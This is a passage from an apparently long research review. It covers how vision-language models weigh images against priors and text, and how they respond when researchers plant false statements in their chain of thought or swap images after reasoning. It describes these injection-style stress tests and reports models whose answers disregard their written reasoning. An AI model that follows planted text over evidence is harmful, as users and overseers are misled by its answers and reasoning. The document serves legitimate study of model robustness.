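Vankadaru and DuTell also tried to give the image more influence by changing the model's internal activity. They picked the 20 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, that did most to push the model towards the image's answer. When they tripled each head's deviation from its average output, nine models switched to the image's answer on 12–33% of the images that the prior had overridden. These percentages come from small counts, such as 20 of 61 images for Emu3, which had the best result, and 8 of 57 for LLaVA-1.5. On a second collection of images, the same change worked better than amplifying randomly chosen heads on only five of the nine models, and it also turned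 some right answers into wrong ones. Its net effect there ranged from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 7.

### When a written passage contradicts the image

Researchers have also disagreed about whether models usually favour the image or the text in the prompt when the two conflict. Deng and colleagues reported in 2025 that models have a "blind faith in text", while others found models that favour the image. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that a single rule accounts for both findings.

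They gave four small open models a question, an image and a passage that supported a different answer. In one example the image shows a blue sky and the passage describes it as grey. They measured the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer with the question alone, with the passage added, with the image added, and with both. The log-odds for the question alone are the prior, $\pi_0$. Subtracting it from the log-odds with only the passage gives the strength of the text's evidence, $e_T$, and doing the same for the image gives $e_V$. The rule predicts the preference when both are present:

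$$s_J=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0.$$

A positive $s_J$ favours the text's answer. The two fitted weights, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, would both be 1 if the model treated the passage and the image as independent evidence and gave each its full value.

This separates how strong the evidence is from how much weight the model gives it. The passages state their answer outright, whereas the model has to interpret the image, so the text's evidence was stronger for every model on every dataset. Qwen3.5-4B gives the image more weight on all three datasets, yet it leans towards the image on only one of them:

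| Qwen3.5-4B | Strength of text evidence relative to image | Weight on text relative to image | Overall contribution of text relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

So a model can follow the text most of the time without being biased towards text. A researcher would find image dominance in Qwen3.5 if they tested it only on scanned documents, but text dominance if they tested it on street scenes.

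Barua and colleagues fitted their rule's weights on examples in which they had degraded the passage, the image, or neither, then tested the rule on new examples in which they had degraded both. The rule explained 69–86% of the variance in the models' preferences. A rival rule, in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, explained 22–35 percentage points less. This suggests that the models blend the two sources.

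Barua and colleagues' rule fits far better than Vankadaru and DuTell's 3–10%, partly because Barua and colleagues measure how much evidence each image gives the model. Vankadaru and DuTell use only the amount of blur, which doesn't distinguish an obvious eagle from an obscure one. But Barua and colleagues' method can't supply the missing measure when the image competes only with the prior, because the model's preference with the image alone is then already the decision that needs predicting.

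The researchers also supplied the passages, so this experiment does not show whether a model gives the same weight to its own chain of thought, which is text in its input too.

### What written reasoning changes

The formulas in both studies describe a single decision. The researchers compared the probabilities of two answers without letting the model reason first, although the three commercial models in Vankadaru and DuTell's study did some reasoning at a low setting. The results would matter less here if reasoning routinely overturned the decision, so the researchers checked whether it did.

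Vankadaru and DuTell asked four versions of open models the same questions with reasoning switched on and off, and the answers matched in 92–96% of the readable pairs. They sampled only 100 items per model, and one model had 59 usable pairs. Barua and colleagues let their models reason about a multiple-choice version of each question. The final choice matched the original preference 75–82% of the time overall, and 82–94% when that preference was strong. Some of the mismatches may come from the change of format.

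These questions require little reasoning, since a model that has detected the eagle only has to name it. Reasoning may help more when the task has several steps. Among the models Vo and colleagues tested, those that reason before answering counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 27–44% of the time, compared with about 9% for the others. On most of the other tasks, reasoning made little difference, and telling models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped only slightly. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then fell, but the models set the length themselves, so the fall may only mean that they reasoned longest about the hardest pictures.

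*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* deals with written reasoning throughout. As an earlier section described, its researchers sampled eight chains of thought per image and found that the right answer often turned up in at least one. They also measured "prior-lock", the chance that $k$ chains drawn from the $n$ sampled ones all choose the answer that common sense suggests. If $p$ of the $n$ chains choose that answer, the value for one image is

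$$\binom{p}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

and the researchers average this over all images. Going from one chain to eight lowered prior-lock by 14–18 percentage points.

One of the images shows a chair floating in mid-air. About seven chains in eight describe it as on the floor, and one of these adds that it is "resting on its legs atop the patterned rug", a false detail like the "patchy consolidations" in the pneumonia example. Roughly one in eight notes that the legs touch nothing. With $n=8$ and $p=7$, prior-lock is 0.875 for one chain, 0.75 for two and 0 for all eight. A single correct chain therefore reduces the eight-chain figure to zero, even though asking once will usually produce the wrong answer.

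The researchers also examined the errors of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered 132 of 285 questions wrongly. In 109 of these cases it chose the common-sense option, although two other wrong options were available, so the prior clearly shaped the errors. But when they told the model to describe exactly what it saw before answering, it corrected only 35 of the 132. They conclude that perception is not the bottleneck. Their evidence supports this for the 35 corrected errors but leaves the cause of the other 97 open. They tried the new prompt only on questions the model had got wrong, so they can't tell how many right answers it would have made wrong.

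A model's expectations can also override the prompt when nothing in the image contradicts them. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models on finished boards from four simple games, asking who had won or lost under either the normal rule or a reversed one. In reversed tic-tac-toe, for example, the player with three in a row loses. The board is the same under both rules, so any difference in accuracy must come from the rule. Alam calls it "semantic fixation" when a model keeps the usual interpretation even though the prompt specifies another.

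Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM, and ran every test twice, once with direct answering and once with a chain of thought. The table gives average accuracy under the normal and the reversed rule.

| Words for the outcome | Direct, normal | Direct, reversed | Chain of thought, normal | Chain of thought, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, loser | 67.1% | 52.5% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
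| KAP, POM | 65.4% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| KAP (favourable), POM (unfavourable) | 66.2% | 53.5% | 85.5% | 77.3% |

The 52.5% score is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two players, so it could reflect confusion, but some models scored well below that. Molmo2-4B got only 34% right under the reversed rule, which suggests that it was often applying the normal one. GPT-5.2 did better overall but still dropped from 88% to 76%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved under the reversed rule, and the gain was slight.

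Written reasoning greatly raised accuracy under both rules but narrowed the gap between them only from 15 percentage points to 11. Changing two words nearly closed the gap, and telling the models that KAP was the good outcome reopened it. When Alam gave the models the board as text instead of an image, an 11-point gap remained with direct answering, so a better image encoder would not remove it.

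## What happens when the reasoning contains a false statement about the image

To measure how a false statement in the reasoning affects the answer, researchers insert one into the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They put it there rather than in the prompt because a model may treat the two differently. Since they wrote the error, they know what it is, where it is and which wrong answer follows from it. They rarely know all this when a model makes its own mistakes. The drawback is that the model didn't come up with the error.

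### One planted sentence

The main experiment of this kind, in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tests ten open-weight thinking models. Its 3,000 questions are drawn equally from photographs of everyday scenes, statistical charts, and mathematics problems presented as page images.

For each question, the researchers prepared a true and a false statement about a detail that decides the answer. One question asks the colour of a tennis player's shorts in a photograph. The shorts are black, and the false statement gives their colour as blue. Another question asks for the sum of two bars in a chart, and the false statement gives the wrong value for one bar, which changes the sum from 0.46 to 0.57.

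The researchers put one statement at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, then had the model continue from there. As controls, they ran every question with nothing inserted, and again with a neutral sentence, "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."

A wrong answer is only evidence of a failure to check if the model can otherwise answer the question. The researchers therefore scored each model on its "capable set", the questions it got right both with nothing inserted and with the true statement. Write $\hat a^{(s)}(x)$ for the model's answer to question $x$ after opening $s$, where $\varnothing$ means no insertion and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the true and false statements. If $a^+$ is the correct answer and $a^-$ is the one that the false statement implies, then

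$$\mathcal C=\{x:\hat a^{(\varnothing)}(x)=a^+\ \text{and}\ \hat a^{(s^+)}(x)=a^+\},$$

$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{|\{x\in\mathcal C:\hat a^{(s^-)}(x)=a^+\}|}{|\mathcal C|},\qquad \text{Adoption}=\frac{|\{x\in\mathcal C:\hat a^{(s^-)}(x)=a^-\}|}{|\mathcal C|}.$$

ERNIE-4.5-VL, for example, has 555 photograph questions in its capable set. After the false statement, it gave the right answer to about 90 of them (16.2% recovery) and the wrong answer implied by the statement to about 416 (75.0% adoption). On the rest, it gave another answer or ran out of space.

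The capable set includes some questions that a model answered correctly by luck, so even an undisturbed model would miss a few of them on another attempt. The results with the neutral sentence show how many it would miss. The first three rows of the table are averages over the ten models.

| | Photographs | Charts | Printed mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
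| Recovery after the false statement | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Adoption after the false statement | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Recovery, Gemma-4-26B (best) | 84.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Recovery, ERNIE-4.5-VL (worst) | 16.2% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

Across all 1,000 photograph questions, average accuracy was 81.7% with nothing inserted, 84.8% with the neutral sentence and 43.4% with the false statement. The neutral sentence encourages the model to look at the image, but that can't account for much of the difference between the neutral sentence and the false statement.

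Models probably recover more often on charts and mathematics problems because a wrong number there contradicts printed figures or leads to an odd result, whereas blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. The mathematics problems also come from a public collection that developers have used for years. Some models may have learned the problems in training and could therefore recover without checking the image.

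The photographs were not especially hard to read. Mean recovery was only 56.5% even on the 544 that all ten models got right unaided. It was 47.5% on questions where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.99 with nothing inserted. This second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A thinking model gives its final answer after reasoning, so a high probability may reflect that reasoning rather than how clearly the model saw the object. For three of the models, the figure is also based on fewer than 50 questions.

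### The same evidence as text

Models might defer to whatever they have already written. To test this, the researchers replaced each image with text containing the same fact: a description of the scene, the chart's data table or the original wording of the mathematics problem. They kept the planted sentence the same and compared the image and text versions on questions that a model could solve in both.

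On the photograph questions, mean recovery rose from 50% with the image to 86% with the description. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 40% to 95%. The gains were smaller on charts (69% to 79%) and mathematics (78% to 87%). So most of these models can reject a false statement in their own thinking, but they do it more reliably when the evidence against it is in words.

Part of the gap on photographs comes from how the researchers wrote the descriptions. They wrote them without reference to the question, then added a clause to any description that left out the deciding detail. Of 500 sampled descriptions, 110 needed an added clause. The gap was 49 percentage points on those and 31 on the other 390. The added clauses probably made the evidence too easy to find, but the gap is still large without them.

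A model that follows the text when it conflicts with the image isn't necessarily giving the image too little weight, because the text may be stronger evidence, as it was in Barua and colleagues' experiment. The word "short-haired" in a description directly contradicts "long hair", while a model has to judge hair length from a picture before it can detect the contradiction. If a model can answer a question in both text and image form, both kinds of evidence are sufficient, but one could still be stronger.

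Qwen3.6-35B was the exception, recovering from the false statement more often with images than with text for photographs (59% against 52%) and charts (79% against 70%), though not for mathematics. In one example, the planted sentence says that a boy has long hair. Given the photograph, the model located the hair, described it and concluded that it was short. Given a text description instead, it stopped reasoning immediately and answered "long". If it often stops early with text, its lower scores there reflect how little it reasons about questions that look easy, rather than any particular skill with images.

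### Wording, placement and size

Models are more likely to adopt the false statement when it begins with "Looking at the image". Adding this phrase lowered recovery for almost every model on every kind of question. Qwen3.6-35B's recovery rate fell from 53% to 33% on photographs and from 85% to 43% on mathematics. One problem asks for $x$ in $2^8=4^x$, and the planted sentence gives the exponent on the left as 10. MiMo-VL-7B ignored the sentence without the phrase, used the printed 8 and answered 4. With the phrase added, it used 10 and answered 5. The phrase falsely implies that the model has already checked the image, which may make it less likely to do so.

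Presenting the false statement as a condition given in the problem had mixed effects. On photographs, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery fell by 40 points, while Kimi-VL-A3B's rose by 38.

The researchers also moved the bare false sentence from the model's thinking to the user's prompt. This would make little difference if models treated all text alike.

| Recovery on photographs | False sentence in the thinking | False sentence in the user's prompt |
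|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17% | 64% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 84% | 37% |
| Mean of ten models | 47% | 52% |

Large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the mean. Kimi and ERNIE reject most false claims from a user but accept the same claims in their own thinking, and Gemma does the reverse. Testing whether a model defers to users therefore doesn't show whether it checks its own reasoning. On mathematics, Gemma's recovery fell from almost 100% to 58% when the user made the claim, but this may not be an error, because a user who shows a printed problem and then states a different quantity could be changing the problem on purpose.

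Larger models recover more often, but not with every increase in size. Within the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on photographs was 14% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 37% for each of those with 4 and 9 billion, and 50% for the one with 35 billion. Accuracy without an inserted sentence stopped improving at 4 billion. The largest model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

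### What models write and where they attend

A model can recover from a false statement about the image by openly correcting it or by continuing as though it weren't there. Two language models, Claude and Gemini, labelled 3,000 of the reasoning traces to measure how often each happened. By their counts, 55–61% of the recoveries were silent, meaning that the reasoning used the true fact and never mentioned the false one, while 21–26% openly corrected the false statement. Among traces that ended in the wrong answer the false statement implied, 2–7% noted any conflict with the image. The two labellers often disagreed about whether a trace noted a conflict, so these figures are rough, but both labellers' counts were low for traces that ended in that wrong answer.

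In a smaller group of traces, the model's final answer contradicts its thinking. In 2,914 of the 24,451 traces in the capable sets, the model explicitly settled on the false answer during thinking, but in 742 of those it still ended with the right answer. Typically the model finished thinking, started the task again in its reply and read the image correctly. Judging the models by their thinking alone would count these 742 traces as failures. The reverse, a correct conclusion in the thinking followed by the false answer, happened 22 times.

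Models that adopt the false statement may have stopped attending to the image. To test this, the researchers fed recorded traces from four models back through those models and measured attention to the image over the first 100 tokens after the false statement. For each model and kind of question, they compared traces that adopted the statement with traces that recovered from it. Nine of the twelve comparisons showed no clear difference. In the other three, the recovered traces showed 30–36% more attention to the image.

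*Seeing Is Not Checking* also measured how strongly two models attended to the object in question, relative to the rest of the photograph. For MiMo-VL-7B, attention was nearly four times as dense on the object whether or not the model recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, it was about three times as dense when the model recovered and one and a half times when it didn't. Loss of attention may therefore contribute to InternVL's errors, but it doesn't explain MiMo's. The paper also reports that training on examples of recovery helped, but increasing attention to the image during generation made little difference.

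A model may attend to the shorts without comparing their colour with the sentence. The researchers used internal states to estimate how far each of the two models favoured the correct answer over the false one at the end of the planted sentence. In 19 of 20 tests, this estimate did not distinguish runs in which the model later recovered from runs in which it adopted the false statement. In InternVL, a clear difference appeared over the next 32 tokens. This suggests that what the model writes first after the false sentence matters a good deal, although the estimate is crude and could have missed an earlier difference.

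### Textual inertia in reasoning about videos

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the term "textual inertia" for the tendency to stick to erroneous text despite the visual evidence (*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*). They studied it with 100 short videos and open-ended questions about what someone in the video could do or would do next.

They started from reasoning that led to the right answer and split it into steps. GPT-4o then listed the entities, attributes and relations in each step and proposed false replacements that would sound natural in context. From these candidates $C$, they chose the one that the model under test found most probable:

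$$c^*=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \tfrac12\left(\mathcal P_{\text{token}}(c)+\mathcal P_{\text{sentence}}(c)\right).$$

The two terms are the average log probabilities of the replacement's tokens and of the whole sentence containing it. Using these probabilities makes the error more like one the model might have made itself than a sentence written in advance for all ten models would be. The model then had to continue from the altered step.

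When the first step named a false entity, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted it or invented support for it in 76–92% of cases. They did the same with false attributes in 50–72% of cases. The models explicitly refuted the error in at most 7% of cases under any condition. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models correct themselves less than 10% of the time, but this excludes what they call passive reflection, in which the model reaches an answer that fits the video without mentioning the error. Passive reflection accounted for 27–49% of cases when the first step contained a false attribute. These cases count as recoveries by the standard of *Seeing Is Not Checking*.

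Models did better when the error came later. Their accuracy ranged from 28% to 50% with a false entity in the first step and from 44% to 71% with one in the third. The researchers attribute this to the correct text that preceded the later error. A late error may also often have no effect on the answer. LongVILA-7B accepted 85 of the 100 false entities in the third step but got 71 questions right, so at least 56 questions count as both accepted and correct. Each model made three attempts per question, and differences in how the researchers combined them could also explain some of this overlap.

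Active Visual-Context Refinement is a remedy that needs no training. When the model is uncertain, it can write a special marker that pauses the reasoning and names a time window in the video. The system then shows the model the frames from that window, or the whole video if the window is invalid. After a correction, a "folding" step adds a short summary of the corrected facts so that the earlier error has less influence on later reasoning. Finally, the system looks for signs of doubt or contradiction in the reasoning and starts again if it finds any.

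The remedy had these effects when the first step named a false entity:

| | Accuracy, no remedy | Accuracy, full remedy | Accuracy, without new frames | Accuracy, without folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-Preview-8B | 36% | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 36% | 28% | 32% |

Nearly all the gain disappears when the model can't retrieve frames. Folding adds three or four correct answers out of 100, which could be due to chance. Explicit refutations rose from 3% to 29% for Keye and from 0% to 31% for Qwen, but both models still accepted the false entity more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues ran these tests only on reasoning with a planted error, so it is unclear how often the checks would disrupt correct reasoning.

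### One clinical detail changed in a medical model's reasoning

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) applied the method to two medical VLMs, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using questions about X-rays and other scans. Each model first wrote its own reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in it, such as whether a finding was present, how large it was or which side it was on, and stated the answer the edited text implied.

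Researchers gave the edited text back to the models in two ways. They either inserted it as the model's own thinking, so the model only had to complete the answer, or put it in the prompt under the label "Evidence:" with an instruction to rely on nothing else. LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited text 73.5% of the time when the text was in its thinking and 33.3% when it was labelled as evidence. For MedGemma, the figures were 61.6% and 55.9%. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the changed detail.

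The title of the paper refers to a further test, in which only the label in the prompt changed and the instruction to rely on the text was gone:

| Where the edited text appeared | LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer | MedGemma gave the implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's own thinking | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Prompt: "Evidence" | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| Prompt: "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |
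| Prompt: "A senior radiologist's note" | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| Prompt: "A medical student's note" | 24.0% | 42.5% |

LLaVA-Med is less likely to follow a finding when told that the finding is its own, but it usually follows the same text when that text replaces its thinking. This fits the reversals between thinking and prompt in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. It also means that a developer can't learn how a model treats its own reasoning by pasting the reasoning into a prompt and calling it the model's own. However, the first row differs from the others in the surrounding instructions as well as the position of the text, so some of the drop from 73.5% to 16.0% may come from the instructions.

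These percentages don't measure how often the models adopt false statements, because changing the decisive detail can also correct reasoning that was wrong. Bhowal and Mahanta didn't restrict the test to questions the models could answer, and LLaVA-Med initially got only 57% of the yes/no questions right. When the edited text was given as evidence in the prompt, 86 of LLaVA-Med's correct answers became wrong and 59 of its wrong answers became correct. When the edited reasoning was placed in the model's own thinking, the model had to answer as soon as it ended and had no chance to check it. This test measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, and for these two models it usually does.

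How much a model's answer depends on its reasoning varies with the detail that is changed. When the reasoning was edited to change whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med's answers followed the edit 86% of the time and MedGemma's 74%. When the edit changed which side the finding was on, the rates were only 17% and 47%, based on 29 and 38 questions. These low rates are not reassuring, because a model that ignores a false "left" in its reasoning would also ignore a true one.

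### Errors that build on each other in conversation

Before researchers edited the thinking of VLMs, they studied whether a model's earlier mistake in a conversation could mislead it. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, wrote nearly 5,000 conversations in which the model appears to have already described the image wrongly, then asked about the misdescribed detail. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71% of these questions correctly on their own and 15% after the false description. GPT-4V's accuracy fell only from 60% to 52%, and it sometimes pointed out the earlier error.

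*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six questions per conversation. The third assumes something false about the image, the fourth and fifth build on it, and the sixth asks the model to look closely again. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 62% of the first questions correctly, 5% of the fifth and 72% of the sixth. GPT-5's accuracy fell less, from 68% on the first to 49% on the fifth, and rose to 78% on the sixth. Jiang and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the models had access to the image all along and that the false text had suppressed it.

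That may be true, but the questions change from turn to turn. GPT-5 did better on the last question than on the first, which it answered before anyone had misled it, so the last question may be easier. It had also fallen to 39% on the second question, which comes before the false assumption. And because the user introduces the falsehood, a model can fail by agreeing with the user, without relying on its own text.

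*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of a misleading caption in the prompt and a misleading opening in the reasoning. Both substantially lowered the accuracy of five reasoning models that other groups had trained from the same base model. Adding "but I think" after the false opening recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the same kind of disclaimer lowered accuracy after a correct opening. Such disclaimers seem to make the models depart from the opening regardless of what the image shows.

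Some of the models that held up best chose the right option by disregarding their reasoning, which had accepted the false opening and argued for the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues count this as a failure of consistency, and it is a failure for anyone who relies on the written reasoning. Commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more accurate and more consistent. However, outsiders can't write into these models' thinking, so the researchers had to instruct them in the prompt to begin with the false text. Gemma's results show that a model can respond very differently to a false claim in the prompt than to one in its thinking.

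### Whether a planted error behaves like the model's own

The neutral sentence shows that not every insertion disrupts these models, and the high recovery with text shows that most of them can reject a planted claim. Neither control shows that a model would respond the same way to a false hypothesis that it formed itself.

Part of the objection can be answered, because nothing in the input indicates whether the model or a researcher wrote the text in the model's thinking. If the model itself had begun its thinking with "The tennis player's shorts are blue", its probabilities for every later token would be the same as when researchers insert those words.

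Inserted errors differ from the model's own, though. The model's unaided answers to questions in the capable set are correct, so it would seldom write the false sentence itself. When it adopts that sentence, it gives up an answer it would otherwise have reached, which is almost the opposite of sticking to a first guess. In the pneumonia example, the initial hypothesis and the written text both pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Wan and colleagues found that text-only models followed a borrowed rationale less often when it conflicted with a strong belief. If the same holds here, a model should find it harder to recover from a false statement that agrees with what it already believed, and the 50% recovery on photographs may be too optimistic for such cases. But a model's natural reasoning may be more tentative than a flat assertion in the first sentence, which would make recovery easier.

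Evidence from errors that models made themselves is scarcer. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning that 16 models wrote about one image influenced their answers about a nearly identical one, mainly through the sentences that stated evidence. That reasoning was correct for the first image, so the study didn't test errors the models made themselves either.

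The closest test is a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues, who asked GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 to describe images in detail. When a model described something that wasn't there, they asked it a question about that mistake, both in the same conversation and separately. Among the questions that a model answered correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of its answers in the conversation repeated the earlier mistake.

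These models are old, and the mistake was in an earlier reply rather than in a chain of thought. Natural mistakes also tend to occur where a model reads the image unreliably, so some of the correct answers to the separate questions may have been lucky guesses. Asking each question several times would show how many. The same procedure would work on current thinking models. Researchers would collect false statements from a model's own reasoning, keep those about details that the model reliably reads correctly in a new session, and let it continue from each one.

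## Why looking at the image again often leaves the answer unchanged

Thinking models often write that they will look at the image again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found "wait" or a similar phrase in 93% of the traces from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 97% of those from the 235-billion-parameter version. A second look could help a model correct a false statement earlier in its reasoning. But on an ordinary question, a model that looks again can produce the same text as one that only writes the phrase, so Shi and colleagues devised a test in which a second look should change the answer.

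### Swapping the image after the reasoning

The test, VisualSwap, has three steps:

1. The model receives an image $I_a$ and a question $Q$, and writes its reasoning $R_a$, including an answer.
2. The researchers replace the image with $I_b$, which looks almost the same but gives the question a different answer.
3. They keep the reasoning, add a cue $P$ that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again", and let the model continue.

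With $\mathcal M$ for the model and $\oplus$ for joining two texts, this is

$$R_a=\mathcal M(I_a,Q),\qquad R_b=\mathcal M(I_b,\,Q,\,R_a\oplus P).$$

A model that really checks the figure should do about as well as if it had seen only $I_b$. In one problem about parallel lines, the first diagram marks an angle as 60°, and the model correctly concludes that a second angle is also 60°. The second diagram marks the first angle as 50°, which makes the second angle 65°. After the cue, the model still uses 60° for the first angle and repeats its old answer.

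The researchers made 800 such pairs from four benchmarks in mathematics and other academic subjects, using an image generator to alter the decisive detail. Five volunteers each compared 50 pairs and found the difference every time. All 15 open models in the test lost accuracy, by between 17.9 and 60.3 percentage points. For four of them, the researchers also tried a separate request from the user:

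| | No swap | Swap, then the model's own cue | Swap, then a request in a new user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The drops in accuracy may be slightly smaller than they look. Shi and colleagues define the baseline as accuracy on the second image, but elsewhere they list the largest thinking model's accuracy as 88.8% on the first image and 84.4% on the second. Measured from 84.4%, that model's accuracy drops by about 50 points instead of 55.

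Thinking models did worse than their instruct counterparts in every family. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, while the instruct version lost 17.9. The gap was narrower for ERNIE-4.5-VL (60.3 against 34.3) and Kimi-VL (42.4 against 27.0). Shi and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reasoning. When they kept only the first quarter of the 235B thinking model's reasoning, its accuracy after the swap averaged 67.5%, against 34.1% with all of it. However, the later parts of the reasoning also contain the conclusion, so removing them changes more than the length.

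The largest thinking model could use the second image even with all the old reasoning in its input. When the researchers closed the model's response and added a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine," the result was 85.4%. An empty user turn gave 37.9%, and an alarming message inside the model's own response ("Image hash mismatch. Manual re-inspection mandated.") gave 47.8%. A thinking model normally begins a new block of thinking with each turn, which may partly explain why these models gained the most.

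### Whether a swapped image is a fair test

Images don't change while a model is reasoning about them, so it makes sense for the model to rely on what it has already written. Similarly, someone who has copied a measurement into a notebook doesn't usually measure again before every calculation. A model that fails VisualSwap could just be relying on its earlier text, which is usually efficient.

The design of the swap partly answers this objection. The researchers reran the model on the whole input with the second image in place, so the input contained no record of an image change. The model had a description that didn't match its image, as it does after misreading a real image. Continuing with a geometry problem is also hard to justify when the image shows something completely unrelated. Yet when Shi and colleagues swapped in such an image, the 235B thinking model noticed only 35.6% of the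 time after its own cue, compared with 98.3% after a user's request.

The old reasoning still differs from most natural mistakes. It is a long, coherent argument that is usually correct about the first image. The model never favoured that argument's conclusion for the second image, so the conclusion is not an initial hypothesis about the second image as this reference defines the term.

Fan and colleagues collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly on ordinary, unswapped images, then asked the models to check the image again. They left the wrong reasoning in the input in one condition and removed it in the other.

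| Errors corrected | Old reasoning kept | Old reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

Keeping the old reasoning lowered the correction rate by 18–26 points. This is some of the best evidence so far that a model's own errors persist because they are written down. However, a model without the old reasoning effectively gets a second attempt, and some second attempts succeed by luck. The comparison also includes only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many right answers the old reasoning would have preserved.

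### Which part of the old reasoning matters

An obvious explanation for these results is that the model copies its earlier final answer. Fan and colleagues tested this on the VisualSwap pairs, using only pairs for which a model could answer the question correctly for both images. They edited the old reasoning before letting the model continue, and averaged the results over 16 models.

With the old reasoning intact, the models gave the old answer 78.8% of the time and the correct new one 14.3%. Removing the sentences that stated evidence lowered the old answer's share to 14.6% and raised the new one's to 59.5%. Removing a similar amount of other text changed almost nothing. Removing only the final answer had little effect on which of the two answers the models assigned the higher probability.

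The sentences removed as "evidence" included intermediate conclusions as well as observations, because a simple rule selected any sentence that contained a number, an answer option, a visual term such as "line" or "left", or a word such as "so" or "therefore". The experiment shows that the body of the reasoning matters more than its last line, but it doesn't separate the effect of the observations from that of the inferences.

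The promise to look again had no measurable effect. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with "Let me continue the reasoning", the rates for four Qwen3-VL models changed by at most 0.8 points. By contrast, in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, a cue to check the planted statement against the image raised recovery on photographs by 2–15 points for all ten models. The planted statement was a single sentence, which is easier to overturn than a complete argument, and the cue came directly after it. But on charts, Qwen3.6-35B recovered less often with the cue, and when the planted statement was true, the cue led the model to abandon about one in five correct answers.

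Since the old text causes the problem, Fan and colleagues repeated the question in a new user turn and blocked attention from that turn to the old reasoning. Across five Qwen models, correct answers for the new image rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, while repeats of the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. However, the method also lost 17.6% of the answers that the models had corrected without it.

The 53.6% probably understates what the models could do, because the researchers capped replies at 256 tokens, which is short for a thinking model. With the remedy in place, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave either the old or the new answer only 37% of the time, although it could answer all of these questions on its own. Many of its replies presumably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

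The two groups disagree about whether a new user turn is enough without the block. Shi and colleagues found large recoveries, but Fan and colleagues found no reliable gain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which repeated its old answer more often than before. Fan and colleagues' test was preliminary and used cruder grading, and Shi and colleagues did not try a new turn with that older instruct model. The evidence for large recoveries is strongest for thinking models with room to reason again.

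### The dispute over attention

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of attention to the image. They compared the attention that image tokens received in the 100 tokens before and after two kinds of prompt, the model's own cue and a user's request. In one layer of the 235B thinking model, the attention score rose by 1.07 after the model's cue and by 2.21 after the user's request.

The score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own cue and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. Comparing these increases exaggerates the difference, because the second score started lower and ended only 18% higher than the first. In the other three reported layers, the final score was 1–29% higher after the user's request. I doubt that a difference this small can explain why accuracy was 34% in one case and 85% in the other.

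An intervention also supports their explanation. Doubling the attention weights on the image raised accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the instruct version. The same change moved recovery by no more than about five points for the two models in *Seeing Is Not Checking*. Both findings can be right, because the models and the amount of misleading text differ. The image and the text compete for attention, so giving the image more weight can weaken the text's influence, and this may matter more when the text is a full chain of thought than when it is a single sentence.

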